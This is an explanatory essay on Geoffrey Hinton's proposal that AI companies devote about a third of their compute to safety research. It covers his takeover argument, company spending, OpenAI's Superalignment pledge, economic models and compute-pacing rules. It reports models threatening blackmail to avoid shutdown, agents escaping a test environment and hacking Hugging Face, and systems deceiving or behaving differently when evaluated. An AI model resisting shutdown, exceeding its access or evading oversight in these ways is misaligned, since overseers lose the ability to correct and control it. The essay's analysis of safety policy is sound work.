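# Geoffrey Hinton's call for a third of AI companies' computing power to go to safety research

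## What Hinton has asked for and why

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist at the University of Toronto. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research on neural networks, layered computer models that learn from examples (Callaway, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton*). That research underlies the language models that AI companies now sell. He worked at Google for more than a decade and left in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. Since then he has urged AI companies to put far more of their resources into safety. His most specific request is that governments make them use about a third of their computing power for it.

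Computing power, or compute, is mostly time on AI chips. Companies use it to train, study and run AI models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute three ways. Capability research makes AI systems more able. Safety research builds the knowledge that makes them less likely to cause serious harm, including by escaping human control. The rest goes to inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' questions. Chip time spent on one use is unavailable for the others, so a company that gave a third of its compute to safety research would have to take most of that third from capability research or inference.

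### How the wording changed

Hinton's earliest version of the request did not include a number. In the spring of 2023, more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that if the United States stopped, China would not. On May 5 he wrote on Twitter that development should continue, given the possible benefits, but that the field should "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). Read literally, this means spending as much on safety as on capability.

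On October 24, 2023, Hinton, his fellow deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and about twenty other academics published a letter asking companies and other funders of AI to spend at least a third of their budgets on safety and ethics. Hemmadi (2023) pointed out in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* that Hinton and Bengio had earlier argued for more, a ratio as high as one to one.

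Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) published a revised text, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science* on May 20, 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funding bodies to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They described this share as comparable to spending on capabilities, though a funder that gives safety exactly a third can still spend twice as much on capabilities. The work they wanted funded includes making models honest and predictable, understanding their inner workings, testing them for dangerous abilities and defending society against misuse, but also reducing bias and representing the values of many populations. A company could count a good deal of ordinary product work under headings like those. They also called for legal requirements, including registration of powerful systems, access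 for outside auditors and licensing of exceptionally capable models, but made the one-third share an appeal rather than proposing a law to fix it.

In a television interview on June 14, 2024, Hinton said he wanted companies to spend 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. The article also uses the phrase "roughly a third", which is the reporter's rounding. Hinton doubted that any company would do this alone, but if all of them had to, he was "not sure they would object", because the burden would be "equally difficult for all of them". Five days later, at the Collision technology conference in Toronto, he said that governments should be "forcing the big AI companies to do lots of safety experiments", according to Web Summit's *Governments should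 force AI firms to run 'lots of safety experiments'* (2024). He did not specify a share of computing power at the conference.

Hinton adopted a third as his own figure for compute in 2025, when he told CBS News in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that companies should give safety research "like a third" of their computing power. His wording, and the 20 to 30 percent he gave the year before, show that he means a rough share, so it would be wrong to hold him to 33 percent rather than 28.

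Hinton spoke in public often in 2026, and addressed a briefing for US senators on September 16 (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*), but no restatement of the fraction from that year has turned up. The closest is his complaint to Kennedy in November that "we're not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to live alongside a superintelligent AI (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). By then he was also arguing for slower development. None of this suggests that he has withdrawn the request for a third.

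News coverage tends to treat a third of the budget and a third of the compute as the same request, but a company could meet either one without meeting the other. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and development, with $6 billion going to compute and $4 billion to staff and other costs. A third of the budget is $3.33 billion. The company could reach that by spending $2.5 billion on safety staff and $0.83 billion on their chips, but safety would then have only 14 percent of the compute. It could instead give safety a third of the compute, worth $2 billion, and hire nobody new, which would put only 20 percent of the budget into safety. Which request makes more sense depends on what safety research lacks. Money can pay for researchers as well as machines, and public funders can provide it. Compute matters most if the main shortage is of experiments on large models, which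 is how Hinton has talked about the problem since June 2024.

### The argument as premises

Hinton has made his case mostly in interviews, a piece at a time. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI systems more intelligent than people may take over, meaning that people irreversibly lose control to them.
2. Research could lower that chance, especially experiments on systems slightly less intelligent than people, done while people can still control them.
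3. This research needs far more compute than it gets.
4. Companies will not supply the compute unless someone compels them, because a company that held back would watch its rivals carry on.
5. Governments can compel companies, and rival governments can cooperate with one another, since none of them wants AI to take over.

From these he concludes that governments should require every leading AI company to devote a large share of its compute to safety research.

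The premises support a large increase in the share of computing power that goes to safety research, but they don't show that it should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in mid-July 2026, by a company estimate that appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Someone who accepts the first premise but rejects the second, thinking the danger real and research unlikely to help, has a reason to stop building such systems but no reason to fund more experiments on them. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors came close to admitting this possibility in 2024, when they wrote that they did not know whether technical work could solve the central problems in time, and that "extreme governance measures" would be necessary if safety stayed too difficult.

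### Why an AI system would want control

The first premise holds only if AI will surpass people and a system that did so might take control from them. Hinton's view on the first point has changed quickly. In June 2024 he gave even odds that AI would become more intelligent than people within twenty years. In September 2026 he told ABC Radio in Australia that most experts now expected it within a decade (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

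His reason for the second is an argument about sub-goals, which he laid out at Collision. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has to be able to break a task into intermediate goals, and gaining more control is an intermediate goal that helps with nearly every task. Even an agent with entirely benevolent aims would therefore find control worth having, and one much more intelligent than people might conclude that it could do its job better if people had no control. The second stage of Hinton's argument is competition. If one system cares slightly more about itself than another and grabs more data centers, it becomes more capable and outcompetes the other. From there, something like evolution favors the most self-interested systems. Neither stage involves human malice, and neither does the version that Ma reported in September 2026, in which an AI "may derive subgoals" that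 lead it to want people gone.

Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at how developers train these systems. Developers reward a model for behavior that scores well, but the score rarely captures everything they meant, so a model can learn to follow its instructions literally rather than as intended. Training examples also never cover every situation, so a model may pursue the wrong goal in a new one. A capable enough system with a wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit flaws in the software behind banking and supply chains. They also described how companies and armies could gradually hand decisions to AI systems because human checking is slow and expensive and competitors have stopped paying for it.

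The sub-goal argument gives a good reason to think that control would be useful to an AI system with almost any aim. It is a weaker reason to think that a given system will seize control, because that depends on what else the system has learned to care about, including whether people object. Hinton said at Collision that an AI told to stop climate change might see that eliminating humanity would do it, but would also be intelligent enough to know that nobody had meant that. Intelligence would protect against such crude misreadings, but a system that understood what people meant would not necessarily act on it, and much safety research is about that problem.

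Some evidence comes from actual systems. Hinton told ABC Radio that models in safety tests had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off, and that models had learned to deceive. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such behavior makes it hard to call the first premise science fiction. But it falls far short of a takeover, and an escape from a test environment gives us no way to estimate the probability that humanity loses control for good.

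### The 10 to 20 percent estimate and Huang's objection

In 2025, CBS News reported that Hinton put the risk of AI eventually taking control from humans at 10 to 20 percent. Other sources attach the same range to different outcomes. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, and *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. At Collision, Hinton described a future in which a superintelligence runs everything and keeps people as something like pets. He called this the good outcome, and it would be a takeover without extinction. If some takeovers leave people alive, extinction by takeover must be less likely than takeover, so a single range cannot be a careful estimate of both.

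In August 2026 Hinton told CNN that figures for the chance of AI killing everyone amount to a "wild guess". On September 9 the presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. Hinton said that 10 percent was not unreasonable and that it would be silly to say 1 percent, but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). A few days later, on ABC Radio, he put the risk well above 1 percent and well below 99 percent.

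Two weeks after the *Newsnight* interview, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the 10 percent figure in an interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*. He said it was "not grounded on science" and, according to Scribner, added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He called it irresponsible to say such things in public, argued that they frighten young people away from college, and brought up Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which was based on a forecast that turned out wrong.

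Huang is right that the 10 percent figure has no calculation behind it, and Hinton had conceded this a month earlier. There is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, and no accepted model that yields 10 percent. Criticism of Hinton's radiologist forecast is also fair, because it overestimated what AI would soon do. But he has also underestimated AI. On *Newsnight* he said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Because he has erred in both directions, his estimates are very uncertain, but that uncertainty does not reduce the risk to zero. A claim that the danger is negligible would also need evidence, and nobody can calculate that probability either, for the same reasons.

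Huang is also closer to Hinton on practice than the quarrel suggests. In the same interview, Dina reports, he said that most AI labs put 80 percent into capability, that he expects the balance to flip, and that the compute used for evaluation could grow tenfold. He seems to have meant checking products before release, as Nvidia does with its chips, which only partly overlaps with research on keeping control of systems more intelligent than people. Still, if the balance flipped, labs would put a larger share into checking than the third Hinton wants them to put into safety.

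In an interview that *The Guardian* published on October 13, 2026, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Constantin quotes him as saying that if you were told a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

This is sound as a point about decisions. People take precautions against dangers that are far from certain, and the worse the outcome, the smaller the chance needed to justify them. Let p be the chance of takeover, r the fraction of that chance that safety research would remove, L the loss if takeover happened, and C the cost of the research. The research is worth paying for when p × r × L is greater than C. If p is 10 percent and r is one tenth, research lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point. If p is 1 percent, research lowers it by a tenth of a point, which could still justify spending a very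 large amount to avoid a loss on the scale of human civilization. So Hinton's 10 percent does not need to be accurate, but p does need to be more than trivial. The sub-goal argument and the recent behavior of AI agents make that reasonable to believe.

The bus comparison doesn't explain where p comes from. Hinton's passenger has been told the odds, presumably by someone who knows about buses, whereas Huang's complaint was that nobody is in a position to tell us the odds for AI. The passenger can also stay at the stop and lose little, while refusing AI means giving up the medical and economic benefits that Hinton himself expects from it. Refusing to board also does nothing to make the bus safer. Taken at face value, the comparison is an argument for not building the system, or for building it later. To justify devoting a third of the world's leading AI companies' compute to safety research,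 Hinton also needs r to be well above zero, and the comparison gives no reason to think it is.

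## What a third of compute means and what companies spend now

Hinton's request could mean a third of all a company's compute or a third of its research compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, divided as they are at the start of Gan's model: 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. A third of all its compute would be 33.3 units, while a third of the 55 units used for research would be 18.3. The 5 units it now spends on safety are 5 percent of all its compute and 9 percent of its research compute.

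The number of extra units needed also depends on where they come from. To give safety a third of research compute, the company can move 13.3 units from capability research. If it takes them from serving customers instead, it needs 20, because each unit it moves also increases the research total.

| Rule and source of the extra compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
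| Starting split | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| A third of research compute, from capability research | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 |
| A third of research compute, from customers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A third of all compute, from capability research | 21.7 | 33.3 | 45 |
| A third of all compute, from customers | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

Read literally, a third of a company's computing power includes the chips that serve customers, but the *Science* paper counted only research and development. Gan cites estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. A third of research compute would therefore have been about 25 percent of OpenAI's total in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025. A rule based on research compute would require a smaller share of the total as a company's sales grow.

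### What companies have disclosed

In 2025 CBS News asked the AI companies mentioned in its story, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, how much of their compute went to safety research. None gave a number.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. It estimates that safety used 6 percent of research and development compute from July 13 to July 20. AI-led research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes. If research and development used 70 percent of Anthropic's compute that week, safety used about 4 percent of the total.

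The figure is rough. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic's filing for its stock offering describes compute as one pool, which the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". One week is also a short sample, since a large training run could lower the safety share even if safety projects kept all their chips. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its whole safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That caution is reasonable, since a researcher who spends a month designing a good test may use very few chips. But Hinton's request is about compute, and Anthropic would need to raise its safety share more than fivefold to meet even the smaller version of it, a third of research compute.

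After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. If a company spent 10 of its 100 units of compute on such work, monitoring would use 2 more. The 20 percent is a share of the monitored work, not of the company's total compute, so it is not as close to Hinton's third as it looks. Monitoring is worth having because it can stop an agent from doing damage today, but it is closer to guarding against current models than to finding out how to control the next one. A company that counted it as safety research could report a large increase without running any new experiments.

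### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI came closest of any company to promising what Hinton wants. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's job was to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

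OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on about six people familiar with the team's work, who said its compute never came close to 20 percent. The team received its allocation through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the trouble got worse after the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start.

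The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI disputed that the commitment was to one team, saying it had always covered safety work across the company. That broader scope would make the pledge easier to keep and harder for outsiders to check.

The wording of the promise was also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last of these, the share the New Yorker reported would have been on schedule when OpenAI closed the team.

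Even a company that kept such a promise in full would soon give safety only a small share of its compute, because the 20 percent refers to compute secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI's chips at that date could supply 100 units a year, and its total then doubled annually. Twenty units a year would be 20 percent of the total in the first year, 10 percent in the second, 5 percent in the third and 2.5 percent in the fourth. If the 20 units were instead spread over the four years, at 5 a year, the share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. Doubling may be too slow an assumption, because Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, according to accounts Gan cites. At that rate, even the more generous reading of 20 units a year ends at 0.3 percent. A fixed share of current compute does not shrink in this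 way, which is one good reason to state the request as Hinton does.

### What the compute would be for

Hinton wants experiments with AI systems slightly less intelligent than people. The Superalignment team ran one of roughly this kind before it closed, and in December 2023 it published results on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for human supervisors and the stronger one for an AI more capable than they are, so researchers can study the problem before such an AI exists. The experiment is informative only if the stronger model is highly capable, and such models are expensive to train and run.

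In several of the research areas in the *Science* paper, results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that larger models are harder to interpret, that some failures in unfamiliar situations get worse as models grow, and that more capable systems are better at producing false but convincing answers. Testing for dangerous abilities also takes a lot of computing power. A model that fails a test may pass it in a slightly different setting or after further training, so evaluators need many attempts before they can conclude much from a failure.

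At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed a goal for the research. He wants to build "maternal instincts" into AI so that systems more intelligent than people would still care about them, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

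Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He wanted engineers to hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans.

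Li's objection has some merit. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. An AI with a mother's feelings might look after people very well and still overrule them whenever it thought they were wrong, leaving them much like the pets in Hinton's Collision scenario. LeCun's version addresses this by adding obedience, but that brings back the old problem that people's instructions rarely capture everything they mean.

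Whichever version one prefers, researchers would also need to tell an AI that cares about people from one that has learned to act as if it did. Bengio and colleagues warn that behavioral tests may fail here, because an advanced system could behave differently when it is being evaluated. So "maternal instincts" is best understood as a goal for safety research that doesn't yet come with a method extra compute could scale up.

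### Whether more compute buys more safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a way to put numbers on the question. His model follows one company over an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. The danger of losing control grows as AI becomes more capable. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and each addition to the stock cuts all later danger by some proportion, so early knowledge is worth more than late knowledge. The speed of learning depends on safety's share of total compute:

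learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(share ÷ 5%)

At the starting share of 5 percent, the rate of learning is 1. Half of that needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so doubling it takes four times the compute. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it from 5 to 33.3 percent, nearly seven times the compute, speeds up learning by about 79 percent.

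If safety's share of compute is 5 percent, the chance of AI takeover in the model is 75 percent. A constant share of 14.8 percent, with all the extra compute taken from customers' use, lowers the chance to 57.7 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their AI services over the period. If they give up 34.5 percent of that value instead, safety can have about 31 percent of compute, close to Hinton's third, and the chance falls to 40.9 percent. The second increase lowers the risk by about as much as the first, but the additional loss to customers is twice as large.

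Timing also matters. For the same cost to customers as the constant 14.8 percent, the company can start with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduce the share in steps, returning to 5 percent halfway through capability development. That lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent. In this model, a third makes more sense as an opening share than as a permanent one.

Gan's main question is whether the compute for safety should come from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of danger. But it also delays better models for customers and the release of the chips that capability research would no longer need once it was finished. If those chips can go straight to serving customers, the delay is a large loss, and the compute should come from serving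 customers. If they can't, some of it should come from capability research. The best constant split is then 40.7 percent for capability, 14.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and the risk falls to 54.8 percent.

Two other conditions shift more of the cut to capability research. The first is that capability research already uses more than about 64 percent of compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses 66 percent in its example of a company under no limits. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and internal use. The second condition is that customers' share has already fallen to 22 percent. From there, taking the next unit from capability research costs the company less, even if every released chip could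 serve customers later. Taking a third of all compute entirely from customers would leave them 16.7 percent, so at the scale Hinton proposes, the model would take at least some of the compute from capability research.

That may slow progress less than expected. In the model, total compute doubles every six months and the pace of research follows the square root of its compute. Halving the compute for capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months. By the same formula, cutting it from 50 units to 21.7, enough to fund the full third, would cause a delay of about five months.

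Gan's results assume that the danger is 75 percent and that safety research can remove a substantial part of it, so they aren't evidence for either claim. He took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his results as conditional on such judgments. He also had to assume how productive safety research is, and chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The results depend mostly on that choice. When he makes safety research a quarter as productive and leaves the underlying danger unchanged, the chance of catastrophe starts at 97.9 percent, and raising the safety share to 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent.

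### Chips, people or ideas

An obvious objection to Hinton's request is that safety research is short of good researchers and good ideas, and that more chips can't replace either. By Gan's formula, if nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, instead of half, raising safety's share of compute from 5 percent to a third would speed up learning by only 16 percent.

The *Science* paper, which Hinton co-wrote, gives the objection some support. Bengio and colleagues say that using more computing power to train bigger models will not solve the safety problems it discusses, that the work needs "dedicated research and engineering efforts", and that parts of it need breakthroughs. They also cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, which suggests a small field. This is weaker evidence against Hinton's proposal than it seems, because he wants the compute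 for safety experiments, not bigger models. Anthropic's remark that safety work usually needs less compute than frontier training is more relevant, though Anthropic has a reason to say so because its own share is 6 percent.

The best evidence on the other side is the Superalignment team, which had about 25 people. A source told Kahn that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and Leike's complaint is consistent with that. But if the New Yorker's figure is right, the team had only 1 or 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. Its shortage is a good reason to think 2 percent was too little for one team in 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 6 percent, and it is hard to see how 25 people could have made good use of a third.

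The answer may be changing as AI systems take over more of the research. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could also do safety research. If so, a company could use more compute to partly make up for a shortage of safety researchers. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so a safety team with many automated interns would still need someone to decide what they should work on.

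Outsiders can't easily check how far this has gone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to study how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to interpret what they had seen.

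## Why he wants companies compelled, and how he rates them

Even if more compute would make AI safer, a company that set it aside for safety on its own would lose ground to its rivals. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and its nearest rival has 90. If only the first gives a third to safety, it has 66.7 units left for everything else and drops to second place. If both give a third, they have 66.7 and 60 left, and the leader keeps the same proportional lead. In this sense, a rule would be "equally difficult for all of them", as Hinton said in June 2024. He told BNN Bloomberg that Microsoft, Google and possibly Amazon, Nvidia and Meta were in a race, and that if any of them pulled out, "the others would keep going".

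The rule would not be quite "equally difficult" for every company, because one with idle chips, or the money to buy more, could spare a third of its computing power more easily than one already turning customers away. The rule would also have to cover all rivals to keep any of them from gaining an advantage.

Hinton doesn't expect the people in charge to choose safety on their own. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him saying in an August 2025 interview that for the companies' owners, "what's driving the research is short-term profits". He added that researchers mostly follow their curiosity about the problem in front of them. He also told CBS News in 2025 that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any. The companies replied that safety was important and that they supported regulation in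 general, but CBS News noted that they had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers had proposed.

The lobbying counts against Hinton's guess that companies might not object to a rule that bound everyone. A company that disliked the race should welcome such a rule, but these companies mostly fought the ones proposed. Some employees in the industry have since moved toward Hinton's position, though they don't decide how their companies use compute. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, those that build the most capable models, signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development deliberately.

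Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that to lead this race Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to build faster. Recruits can also reward only the practices they can see. That may be enough to spread a cheap, visible practice, but a third of compute is expensive, and outsiders can't check whether a company spends it on safety. Amodei also wants governments to make other companies match some of what Anthropic does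 voluntarily.

### His judgments of the companies

Of the companies Hinton has commented on in interviews, Anthropic comes off best, though he has never published a ranking. In November 2026 he told Kennedy, of Channel 4 News, that it "worries more about safety than the other companies", and that it was good that it warned people of the dangers. He was asking whether someone should work there in the hope that it wins, or try to slow everything down. Kennedy describes him as firmly in favor of slowing down, and he was not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that it must carry on in case China gets there first. Even Anthropic, by its own estimate, gives safety far less than a third of its research compute, which supports the case for compulsion.

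His view of Google has changed the most. In June 2024 he told BNN Bloomberg that the company had been "very responsible" while it had a big lead, because it built chatbots and kept them in-house. He said Google did this because it feared that a chatbot would spoil its good reputation by saying something prejudiced. He also said that it wasn't doing much work on safety. After OpenAI used Google's research on transformers, the network design behind today's language models, to build something as good, Google "couldn't help" joining the race. In 2025 CBS News reported that he was particularly disappointed with Google for reversing its stance on military uses of AI. In both interviews he was talking about the whole company, not its laboratory Google DeepMind.

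Hinton's best example for his argument is Google, which was cautious when it had no serious competitor and much less cautious once it did. But the example is about releasing products, and a company can hold back a chatbot without running any safety experiments.

He has been harsher about OpenAI. In June 2024 he said Ilya Sutskever left because of a dispute over resources, in which people interested in safety wanted a lot of resources and people interested in profits, "like Sam Altman", did not. Hinton is not a neutral source, since Sutskever is his former doctoral student, but his account fits what members of the Superalignment team said about their shortage of compute. OpenAI has disputed that it broke its promise to them.

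Hinton has said much less about Meta and xAI. In June 2024 he mentioned Meta only as a possible competitor in the race. CBS News lists xAI, Google and OpenAI among the companies he accused in 2025 of putting profits ahead of safety. He has also said he agrees with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, that AI is a real threat, but disagrees with him about much else.

### How a required share could work

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, offers a detailed design for the kind of rule Hinton wants. In one of its four options, each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers. At least 25 percent would have to go to safety research that the company publishes, or to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave no more than 5 percent for capability research. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the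 figures, and the government would adjust the minimums as it measured how fast models were improving.

A company could get around the customer minimum by renting its models to an outside firm, having that firm generate training data with them, and buying the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers.

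The plan would give safety a quarter of all compute and leave only 5 percent for capability research. Safety would then have 25 of every 30 units used for research, far more than a third, even though its share of all compute would be smaller than the third Hinton asked for. The plan's purpose also differs from Hinton's, since it is mainly meant to slow capability research.

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler version that would cap capability research and move the freed compute to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. The table compares their example with the August plan and with the starting split in Gan's model. All figures are percentages, and the last column counts only capability and safety research in the total.

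| Split | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Misuse filters and idle chips | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting split | 50 | 5 | 45 | not counted | 9 |
| AI Futures Project, both minimums | 5 | 25 | 70 | not counted | 83 |
| Dean and Larsen, no limits | 66 | 4 | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| Dean and Larsen, with a cap | 20 | 11 | 51 | 18 | 35 |

In the capped example, safety gets just over a third of research compute but only 11 percent of the total. The share rises mostly because capability research shrinks. A company could therefore meet the smaller version of Hinton's request without giving safety any more compute. If it started with 50 units of capability research and 5 of safety research, it could reach a third by cutting capability to 10. This cut might still reduce the danger, but it wouldn't produce the experiments he wants.

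### Telling safety research from capability research

A safety minimum gives companies a reason to relabel their projects as safety research, and a regulator would often struggle to prove them wrong. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both easier to control and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and commercial benefits, and companies know far more about their own projects than any regulator does.

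Its solution is to have companies publish the code and results of experiments run on their safety compute. Auditors would then only have to check that companies had published them, not judge what each experiment was for. Companies would have less reason to use safety compute for capability research, because they would bear the full cost while competitors shared the benefit. Outsiders could also spot blatant cheating.

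I think this is a clever idea, but the incentive is weaker than it looks.

A company under the rule has to spend the 25 percent on published work anyway, so the chips cost it the same whichever project it picks. Publishing a result takes away the company's lead over rivals, but the company can still use the result to improve its own products, so it might prefer work that makes its models more useful to work that only makes them safer. Any capability gains would also reach developers whom the rule doesn't cover.

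The AI Futures Project allows for some of this. It assumes that safety research would also advance capability, by the equivalent of another 5 percent of compute, which doubles what the rule leaves for capability. It would also start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, which would be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it to 25 percent only once the arrangement was producing safety progress.

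A company that must publish everything will keep its production code and best methods out of its safety experiments, because rivals could copy them. Researchers may then learn less about the systems that matter, and Hinton wants experiments on the most capable systems people can still control. Under the plan, companies can therefore withhold code that would reveal a model's design, and researchers can ask the auditors for further exceptions. Each exception brings back some of the case-by-case judgment that mandatory publication was supposed to avoid.

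Dean and Larsen would make relabeling harder by classing compute as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if the work also makes AI safer. Under a rule like Hinton's, this definition would deny companies credit for a good deal of honest safety research. Companies would log every job, sort the jobs with a mixture of AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They would also describe a random sample of the projects classed as non-capability work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, and estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

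Almost any limit on AI research would first require some system of this kind. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade nearly any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. The same goes for a safety share, since auditors can't verify that a third of a company's compute goes to safety research unless they know the total.

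### Legal authority and existing rules

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on its post replied that no law allows this. Federal agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and according to this reader no federal statute mentions how companies allocate compute. Emergency powers are a poor fit. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize peacetime tariffs, and it counted the lack of any precedent against the president. The Defense Production Act is a wartime tool for increasing factory production, so using it to make data centers do less would be equally novel. The reader estimated that passing a new statute, setting up an agency to run it and writing the detailed rules would take four to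 six years.

Other readers answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks, and that the government already blocks the release of models it considers dangerous, even without a specific law. Congress can act that quickly, but only in an emergency. Informal pressure is a poor basis for Hinton's rule because a president could pressure one company and spare another. If companies will accept the burden only when it is equal, Congress would need to write it into law.

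The auditors also need legal backing, such as the right of entry that bank examiners have. Another commenter noted that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when an audit might delay a training run.

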